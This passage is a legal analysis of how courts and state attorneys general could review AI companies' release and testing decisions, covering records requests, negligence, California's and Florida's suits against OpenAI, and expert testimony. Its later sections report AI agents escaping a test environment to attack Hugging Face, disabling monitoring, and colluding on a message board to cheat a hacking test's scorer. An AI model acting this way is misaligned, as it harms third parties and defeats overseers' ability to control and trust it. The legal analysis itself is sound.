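A stockholder who suspects wrongdoing can ask for company records under section 220 before she sues. She needs a proper purpose and a "credible basis" for her suspicion, which means some evidence but not proof. Until 2025, courts could order the company to give her whatever records she needed for that purpose, occasionally including emails.

SB 21, the 2025 law that also created the safe harbours for conflicted deals, replaced this approach with a list. The list covers the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions, annual financial statements, directors' independence questionnaires and a few other formal records. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce what the law firm Reed Smith calls their "functional equivalents", so a board cannot hide a decision by keeping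 no record of it.

For anything else, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary and essential. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) says that under the old law she only had to show that her need was more likely than not. The Court of Chancery has since interpreted the new standard to mean "highly probable, reasonably certain, and free from serious doubt", according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The stockholder in that case won by default, so the ruling is a poor guide to contested cases.

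Under the current list, a stockholder could still get evidence like Blue Bell's minutes or the slides shown to Clovis's directors, but would have much more trouble getting an email like the one the Boeing director sent about quality. Even under the old law, emails were "the exception and not the rule", according to Morris James (2026), which was describing a December 2025 decision about The Trade Desk, an advertising company.

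This matters in AI cases because minutes often reveal very little. The minutes for the early release might record only that the directors "discussed the model's readiness". The evaluations would show which tests the safety team had finished and what it had found. Messages between executives might show that they set the launch date before asking about safety. In a case about OpenAI, a judge may have to decide whether directors considered revenue at all, and such messages could be the best evidence.

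The stockholder would get the evaluations if the board had received them before it voted. If only the chief executive had received them, the stockholder would have to meet the higher standard. A board that asks for less information therefore has less to hand over, although this would also help her argue that the board was uninformed. The list is even less useful for the safety budget cut, because if executives reduced the safety team's chips without a board vote, there may be no board action for any materials to relate to.

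She also needs a reason to ask, and for AI companies this will often come from the press. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court allowed a Paramount stockholder to inspect records based on news reports. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the court accepted "sufficiently reliable" hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that appears after the stockholder makes her request. Skadden (2026), another law firm, describes a later case in which a magistrate followed this reasoning and called a newspaper's use of anonymous sources "routine and unremarkable". A detailed article that quotes unnamed testers, as the articles about GPT-4o did, might therefore be enough. But the Paramount ruling applied the old statute, and Skadden notes that the legislature meant the new one to keep inspections narrow.

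### What a court could order

The usual remedy in a derivative suit is damages to the company, so if the company made money by releasing a model early, there may be nothing to award. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the company could recover what it had paid in settlements, but the hospital would receive nothing from the suit.

An injunction before the launch would be more useful, but the stockholder would have only two weeks to meet much the same test that Elon Musk failed in March 2025. A company gets five business days to answer a request for records, and if it refuses, she must file a separate suit to obtain them. Without a leak, she would almost certainly not have enough evidence in time. She might also struggle to prove that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, because danger to strangers is not an injury to the company or its stockholders.

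After the launch, a judge could order the company to withdraw the model or restrict access to it if it runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, no order can bring back the copies. Even when the company still controls the model, a judge would hesitate to cut off thousands of customers who had broken no law. By the time of a trial, the company might already have withdrawn the model and replaced it with a newer one.

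The court could also issue a declaration, which is a ruling on the parties' rights that orders nobody to do anything. A declaration would come too late for a single release. It could still be useful in a dispute about what a charter means, such as whether a launch date is one of OpenAI's "safety and security issues", because the board will face the same question at the next release.

### Why the costly delay attracts the lawsuit

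A stockholder who objects to a costly delay can quantify the loss. She probably also knows about the delay, because a company that misses an announced launch has to explain why. A board that cuts testing from eight weeks to two does not have to explain the cut. The MPower case fits this pattern, since the plaintiffs there complained only about money.

Lawyers' fees have the same effect. Stockholders' lawyers usually get paid only if they win or settle, often with a share of the recovery. A suit over $5 billion is worth that risk to them, but a suit to give a safety team six more weeks may bring in no money. Courts do sometimes award fees for results other than cash. For example, most of the $90 million that Facebook spent on the share dispute went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, even though their clients had only stopped a plan.

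Anthropic's largest outside stockholders are also unlikely to object if the company moves fast. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Zinner counts five of them that already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so those five gain from its growth as both suppliers and stockholders.

Pension funds and index funds own shares in the hospitals and banks that a dangerous model could harm, but they probably could not sue an AI company's directors over those losses, even if they held its stock. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against Meta's directors. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that the directors had maximised Meta's profits at the expense of his other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that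 company, not as owners of a diversified portfolio. Under that rule, a fund with $10 billion in banks and $1 billion in Meta could not use its Meta shares to sue over the banks' losses.

Stockholders can also sue under federal securities law if a company misled them, for example by saying it had finished tests it had skipped. Judges do not defer to directors on whether a statement was true. But these suits compensate investors only for losses on their shares, and companies can protect themselves by warning of the dangers. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity".

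## Lawsuits by states and injured people

Someone injured by an AI model can sue the company that made it without owning its stock or showing that its directors failed their stockholders. The business judgment rule gives the company no defence against such a suit, because the rule covers what directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. Negligence, product liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law cover what a company owes to everyone else, and each has its own standard. Even if a board studied a release for a month and defeated a stockholder suit over it in Delaware, the company could therefore still lose a suit brought by a hospital in another state.

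In Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association (1986), the California Supreme Court distinguished directors' fiduciary duties from their duty to avoid negligently injuring people. A condominium owner installed outdoor lights after a burglary, but the directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. An intruder raped and robbed her on the night she switched them off. The court rejected her claim that the directors had breached a fiduciary duty. But it let her sue the association and the directors for negligence, because the business judgment rule does not protect directors who personally take part in a decision that injures someone. An exculpation clause would not have helped the directors either, because such clauses cover only duties to the company and its stockholders.

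### How a court weighs the cost of a safety test

In a negligence suit, the judge or jury does what a Delaware judge normally refuses to do, and decides whether the company's choice was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. A precaution costs B, and leaving it out creates a probability P of a loss L. A company that leaves it out is negligent if

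B < P × L

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose the six weeks of testing skipped in the early release would have cost the company $300 million in profit. After only two weeks of tests, there is a 3% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack that does $30 billion of damage. In the full eight weeks, the company would have found and fixed some weaknesses, lowering the chance to 1%. P is the difference, 2 percentage points, because the company is at fault only for the risk that the tests would have removed. P × L is then $600 million, twice the cost of the tests, so the release was negligent. If the extra tests would have lowered the chance only to 2.5%, P × L would be $150 million and the release would have been reasonable.

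Nobody can measure such a probability well, and juries rarely see the formula. They usually hear that a company must be as careful as a reasonable person would be. But the formula shows how negligence differs from corporate law, because L includes the hospitals' losses. Suppose many victims could never prove their claims, so the company expected to pay only $2 billion after an attack. The extra 2 points of risk would then add only $40 million to its expected payments, and a board that thought only about stockholders would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on tests.

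A written estimate of the lost revenue might protect Anthropic's directors from stockholders, but it could badly hurt the company in front of a jury. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), jurors heard that Ford had known of cheap ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank and had not used them. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

The safety budget cut would be much harder to challenge. An injured hospital would have to identify the research that the lost chips would have supported and show that this research would have prevented the attack. The costly delay should not lead to injury claims, since a company has no general duty to sell people a model.

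Even a good negligence claim over the early release could fail because California generally does not allow such claims for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they had lost. If hackers used a model to take a payment network offline for a week, shops that lost sales might also be unable to recover that income.

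### When a whole industry skips a precaution

An industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find that the custom itself was careless. In March 1928, two tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held in The T.J. Hooper (1932) that the owners were still at fault, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

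AI developers have customs too. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A company that did the same could point to its competitors, but a jury could still decide that all of them should have used stronger controls. In the early release, the directors could not defend two weeks of testing just by showing that their rival had also tested for two weeks.

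### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 AI agents running on those models got out of the test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company. The agents accessed five customer datasets before Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its tests days later.

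California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to a BBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), this appears to be the first suit by a state over the attack. In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that OpenAI removes many safeguards from its models during experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

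The first of Bonta's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, he needs to show only that it was likely to mislead people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. Whether a practice is unfair is closer to a negligence question. Under one common test, the judge weighs the practice's harm against its usefulness. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in government suits of this kind, so a single judge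 would decide.

His second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. Courts have disagreed about how far this doctrine reaches. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control its pills after selling them. OpenAI would have difficulty using that argument, since the agents were running in its own tests. It could argue more plausibly that one contained attack on one company did not interfere with the public's rights.

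Bonta responds that the attack was not isolated. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. If most of the 80 were serious, the public faces the kind of continuing danger that nuisance law is meant to address, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether they were. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The undisclosed incidents may help him more with the deception claim, though he would still have to show that OpenAI's statements implied its account was more complete than it was.

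He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 for 80 incidents, or $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack counted separately. Judges have counted even more violations in advertising cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, with a separate penalty for each of many thousands of misleading communications.

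OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point relies partly on industry custom, which would not be a complete defence even in a negligence case. The second helps OpenAI more, because a judge has less reason to issue an order if the company has already fixed the problem.

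As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have filed anything in court, and the court does not appear to have ruled. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after formally receiving the complaint. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the excerpts in the article contain no new claims.

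### Why the state did not plead breach of fiduciary duty

Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is very close to what the mission-only rule forbids its directors to do. He does not claim that any director broke that rule or breached a fiduciary duty, and he does not seem to have explained why not.

One likely reason is that Bonta would have had to prove much more. California owns no stock in OpenAI Group PBC, so it cannot enforce the duties that the company's directors owe to stockholders. It could use charity law against the Foundation's directors, but a court would defer to them on how to pursue the mission. Bonta would need evidence of what they knew and why they acted, and he says OpenAI has withheld even basic facts about the incidents. Under the two laws he chose, he can win without showing what any director was thinking.

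The remedies also suit the attorney general's purpose better, because he wants safer tests, and a finding that directors neglected a charity might only have led to new directors. His demand for penalties from the Foundation is already somewhat odd, because his office is responsible for protecting its charitable assets.

Politics may also have played a part. Bonta had negotiated the 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, and he said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that its terms would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A claim that the Foundation had neglected its duties would have raised the question of whether those terms had failed within a year. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has urged him to revisit the agreement and examine whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

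He may still do so. If this suit gives him access to OpenAI's board papers and internal messages, he could learn whether directors considered revenue when deciding how to run the tests. Evidence that they did could support a later claim under the memorandum or charity law.

### What a judge would have to order

An order to "use adequate safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce, because OpenAI could not tell in advance what would violate it. In LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission (2018), a federal appeals court struck down an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. That ruling does not bind California courts, but they also require injunctions to be clear enough to obey.

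The judge would therefore have to choose particular safeguards. She could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on a model without its usual protections unless the test environment has no route to the internet and staff can stop the test at any hour. OpenAI has already chosen some safeguards itself. In August it promised more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). The court would need little technical judgment to order OpenAI to keep those promises, though they too would need more precise wording.

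But specific orders quickly become outdated. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta points out in his complaint. A judge who had ordered a certain kind of monitoring in September might have had to change the order a month later. A judge could instead appoint an independent expert to inspect the tests and report back every few months. This would make the order easier to update, but it would leave the court supervising an AI laboratory for years. Many government suits end in a settlement in which the company accepts such a monitor, and the judge only has to approve the terms.

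In the early-release case, a state could ask for an order delaying the launch until the company finishes its tests. Such an order would be easier to write and supervise than one about how to run the tests. The state would still need to learn about the cut in testing within two weeks and persuade the judge that the danger was serious.

### Florida's suit, and the claim against Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before California did. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety and ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company. His suit concerns ChatGPT rather than experimental agents. He alleges that the chatbot encourages self-harm and violence, collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight, and was released with false assurances that it was safe. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive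 trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

Florida also sued Sam Altman personally. In a stockholder's suit, Altman might claim the protection of the business judgment rule as an officer. He cannot claim it against Florida, but the state has to show more than that he runs the company. An executive is liable for a company's wrongs if he directed them or took part in them. It could be enough if Altman personally moved a launch date forward after reading a warning, but probably not if he approved a budget and others cut the tests. A plaintiff using the name Jane Doe has also sued Altman, the Foundation and three other OpenAI entities in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private suit in San Francisco.

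Boone reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by the time California filed. A coalition of other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24.

Four days before California's suit, four nonprofits sued five frontier developers at once. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite loss-of-control incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. One of their lawyers is Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an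 organisation spent responding to the practice it is challenging can count as such a loss. If the nonprofits qualify, members of the public will have a way to sue that corporate law does not give them.

| Plaintiff | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Main relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | Damages, court orders, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Four nonprofits | November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Court orders only |
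| California | November 16 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Court orders, profits, $2,500 per violation for each defendant |

### Rulings on releases and testing

No court appears to have decided that an AI company released a model too early or tested it too little. The closest ruling came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let claims for negligence and product liability go forward. She treated the chatbot app as a product, at least where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the design was defective or what tests might have revealed.

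Her ruling matters because product liability can be stricter than negligence. In many states, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, so how well the board deliberated would make no difference. Other courts may not agree that a chatbot is a product, and the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale.

In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch ahead of Google. Even if a jury finds that the company rushed the release, the Raines will also have to prove that fuller tests would have found the danger and led OpenAI to fix it. Testing whether the model would help with cyberattacks, for instance, would not have shown how it talked to a suicidal teenager.

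### What companies tell investors about safety

Federal securities law does not require a company to test its models, so a judge has to decide only whether the company told investors the truth about its tests. She can do that without knowing whether two weeks of testing was enough.

Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market. After the first 737 MAX crash, the company had told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The regulator said Boeing already knew that the software involved posed a safety problem and was working to change it. The regulator did not have to show that Boeing should have designed the plane differently. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's former chief executive, paid $1 million, and neither he nor the company admitted the allegations.

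Warnings can be misleading too. Alphabet told investors in 2018 that privacy failures could damage its business, although its managers had already discovered one in its social network Google+. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue, because Alphabet had warned that something might happen when it already had. OpenAI could make the same mistake if it sells shares to the public in 2027 and warns that agents "may" escape from tests without disclosing the 80 incidents.

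In most securities suits, investors must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Vague assurances such as "safety is our priority" usually can't support a claim, because courts assume investors do not rely on them. Opinions also usually don't create liability if the speaker honestly holds them and does not leave out facts that undermine them. A company can therefore reduce its risk by making fewer specific statements about safety, which would leave investors and the public less informed.

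The rules are much stricter for the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public. If Anthropic's filing contained an important false statement about its safety work, investors who bought in the offering could recover their losses even if the company had believed the statement. Its directors would also be liable unless they could prove that they had investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. Merely avoiding gross negligence would not protect them, although it can in Delaware.

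### Objections to regulation by lawsuit

Many business groups dislike suits of this kind because judges and elected attorneys general end up writing rules that legislatures chose not to write. For example, New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases from its RAISE Act, and a judge who blocked such a release as a public nuisance would restore much of that ban. But lawmakers know about negligence and nuisance law and can limit it when they want to. Congress protected gun makers from most such suits in 2005 but does not appear to have done anything similar for AI developers.

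The standards will also be uneven. A Florida jury could find a model defective that a California judge considers acceptable, and OpenAI can reasonably complain if it has to follow a court order on testing that doesn't apply to its competitors. Carmakers have faced different juries in different states for decades, but they can design to detailed federal safety standards, which AI developers don't have. The nonprofits' suit avoids singling out one company, though a judge would still have to examine five different sets of safeguards.

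Hindsight is a more serious problem. In an experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), about three quarters of the participants who considered a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Jurors who have heard that an attack disabled a hospital's computers could easily judge a 0.5% risk to have been 5%. They are less likely to do so if they can read what people wrote before the attack. On June 27, weeks before the attack became public, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test, and a judge can ask what a careful company would have done with that information that day.

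Lawsuits can also discourage companies from reporting their own failures. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admissions and published research, including its October report about agents that disabled monitoring, so a company lawyer might conclude that publishing nothing is safer. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI left out. He argues that because OpenAI has said nothing about some 50 incidents, the public still does not know how dangerous its tests are.

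## Whether judges can assess technical safety claims

If a lawsuit over the early release went to trial, the safety team would tell the judge that two weeks of testing was far too short, and the company would bring an expert to say that it was long enough. The judge would probably never have trained or tested an AI model. It is tempting to conclude that she should leave the decision to the company, for these reasons:

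1. Whether an AI model is safe is a question for experts.
2. Judges are not experts in AI.
3. The experts disagree, so a judge cannot simply adopt their view.
4. Courts should therefore defer to the company.

Few of the lawsuits an AI company might face require a judge to decide whether a model is safe. Judges are not AI experts, and AI experts disagree with each other, but a judge's lack of expertise is not in itself a reason to trust the company.

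### Four questions a court might face

| Question | Where it arises | What the judge examines |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board receive the safety report? | Duties of care and oversight | Minutes, board papers, emails |
| Did the company follow its own procedure? | California's SB 53, duty of oversight | The published framework, test logs |
| Was a public statement true? | Securities and consumer protection law | The statement, the internal results |
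| Was the model safe enough? | Negligence, product liability, nuisance | Test results and expert opinion on what they mean |

Judges have to assess the science only when they must decide whether a model was safe enough. In the Boeing and Blue Bell cases, the judges needed the boards' records but no expertise in aircraft software or bacteria. Suppose an AI company promised in its safety framework to try 400 times to get each new model to help with a cyberattack. A judge can count the attempts in the log without knowing whether 400 is a sensible number.

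The line isn't always clear. A framework might promise that testers will make "adequate" efforts to bring out a dangerous ability, or a company might tell the public that its safeguards are "robust". The judge would need an expert to explain what people in the field mean by those words. That is a much smaller task than deciding whether the model is safe, and courts do something similar in disputes over whether a builder's work met the standards of the trade.

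In the example of the costly delay, a stockholder might argue that the model was never dangerous. The judge would not have to decide whether that was true, because the directors need only have been informed and honest when they concluded that it was dangerous. The example of the safety budget cut is harder, because no expert could say with much confidence what the unfunded research would have found.

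### What judges know about science

In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published the best-known survey of judges' scientific knowledge. They asked 400 state trial judges about the criteria that the US Supreme Court had given federal courts for screening scientific testimony. The judges overwhelmingly agreed that they should keep bad science out of court. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

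If a company reports that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a judge should ask how many such requests the model receives, because out of a million the filter would still let through 10,000.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study that one side wanted to use in court. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. AI developers run similar studies when they test whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack. They compare people who use the model with a control group that has only the internet. Without that group, the results would show little about whether the model helped.

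Both studies probably understate how well judges assess scientific evidence in court. The judges had to answer without help, whereas in a real case the opposing lawyers would point out the missing control group. The survey is also 25 years old and did not test the specialist judges on the Court of Chancery, who regularly choose between experts' valuations of companies.

Antitrust cases suggest that judges have more trouble with complex evidence. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011) examined federal antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. Parties were more likely to appeal decisions that depended on complex economic evidence, and less likely to appeal those by judges with basic training in economics. An appeal doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, and the training seemed to help mainly in simpler cases. Still, a short course on how companies test models might be useful to judges.

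The Supreme Court made an elementary technical mistake in Ohio v. EPA (2024), a case about smog. Its opinion at first referred repeatedly to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue. The Court corrected the text within a day or so. The mistake did not affect the ruling, because the majority decided only that the EPA had probably failed to answer an objection to its plan.

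### Judging after the accident

Hindsight misleads judges as well as jurors. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports a test of 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a prisoner whom a trial court had penalised for filing a lawsuit. Different groups read different outcomes of his appeal, and each judge then chose the outcome they thought had been most likely beforehand. About four in five of those told that the appeals court had upheld the penalty chose that outcome, compared with far fewer of the other judges.

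The researchers tested four other common reasoning errors, and each affected the judges significantly. The judges were somewhat better than laypeople at avoiding the "inverse fallacy". An example of this fallacy is assuming that because a test catches 90% of deceptive models, a model that fails it is 90% likely to be deceptive.

Later work confirmed the problem in a setting closer to an AI injury suit. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 study in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence. But hindsight doesn't distort every kind of ruling. In 2011 the three American researchers reported on more than 900 judges who had considered whether police had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had turned up evidence of a crime ruled much like those who didn't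 know. Search law gives judges fairly detailed rules to apply, which may have limited the bias.

Hindsight bias is a better argument for deference than judges' lack of technical knowledge, because a judge with a computer science degree would still be prone to it. Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998 that the business judgment rule is partly a defence against this bias. The bias matters most when a disaster follows an early release and stockholders sue. If a stockholder asks for an injunction before the launch, there is no outcome yet to bias the judge. In a suit over a costly delay, the only outcome the judge knows is the lost revenue, so hindsight could make her too hard on a cautious board.

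### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Judges can get help from expert witnesses in assessing technical safety claims. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion if it would help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The side that calls the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these conditions.

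The Supreme Court set out how to apply the rule in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. It told trial judges to act as gatekeepers by considering whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often the method gives wrong answers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that this would require judges to become "amateur scientists", and said he did not know what the majority meant by falsifiability. In 1999 the Court extended the test to engineers and other technical experts.

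Delaware takes much the same approach. The Court of Chancery has no jury to protect from bad science, so its judges can hear expert testimony of doubtful reliability and decide afterwards how much weight to give it.

An expert who had attacked a model 500 times and succeeded 40 times would have little trouble under Daubert, because another team could repeat the tests. Warnings about future AI systems fit the criteria less well. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to deal with some before the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk's expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions, on which she ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

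| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Admitted |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

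OpenAI had objected that Russell offered no opinion on its own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers thought his evidence could still help a jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also dismissed his view of the industry's incentives as "say-so", but she accepted it because of his experience and his evidence of massive private investment.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe because he had supported it with other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer attributed a figure of 1% to 3% a year over ten years to Russell himself. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, and that he did not adopt the numbers. She ruled that an expert cannot simply pass on what others have said,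 and that such unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. The estimate was imprecise, but the judge let him testify because he had explained how he reached it, and she noted that the issue was not whether she agreed with him. An AI expert who analyzed a catastrophic risk himself and defended his own estimate might therefore get further than Russell did. The judge's ruling on Russell also seems broader than her reasons justified, since she could have excluded the borrowed probabilities and still let him explain how a neglected risk might become a catastrophe.

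Musk's lawyer Steve Molo tried again on April 30, arguing that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold one someday.

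Russell then told the jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He was Musk's only expert on the technology itself. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that his testimony alone did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular commitment. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to weigh Russell's testimony. Gonzalez Rogers was able to separate acceptable expert claims from unacceptable ones, but nobody asked her to decide whether any OpenAI model was safe.

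### Experts who work for the court

Russell charged Musk $5,000 an hour. An expert hired by one side may be honest, but that side chose him because his views helped its case. Under Rule 706, a federal judge can instead appoint an expert, who must report his findings to both sides and whom either side can question under oath. In a civil case, the parties share the cost as the judge directs.

Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but they seldom do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so. A well-known example comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women claimed that the implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields in 1996,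 and two years later they reported that they had found no good evidence of a link. The panel was thorough and neutral, but a company would probably have replaced an AI model by the time a similar panel reported on it.

A judge can also appoint a special master, an outsider who takes over part of the court's work, such as reading confidential documents or checking that a company obeys an order. In a dispute over the early release, a special master could examine the test logs without making public the company's secrets or instructions for a cyberattack. But the special master cannot decide the case for the judge. In 1998 a federal appeals court removed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a case against Microsoft because the trial judge had referred the central issues to him.

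Neutral experts have already worked inside an AI company, though no court sent them. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a report of the same title that OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and had not paid them.

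Investigators learned within six days that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. A judge would find this kind of evidence very useful and could understand it without training in computer science.

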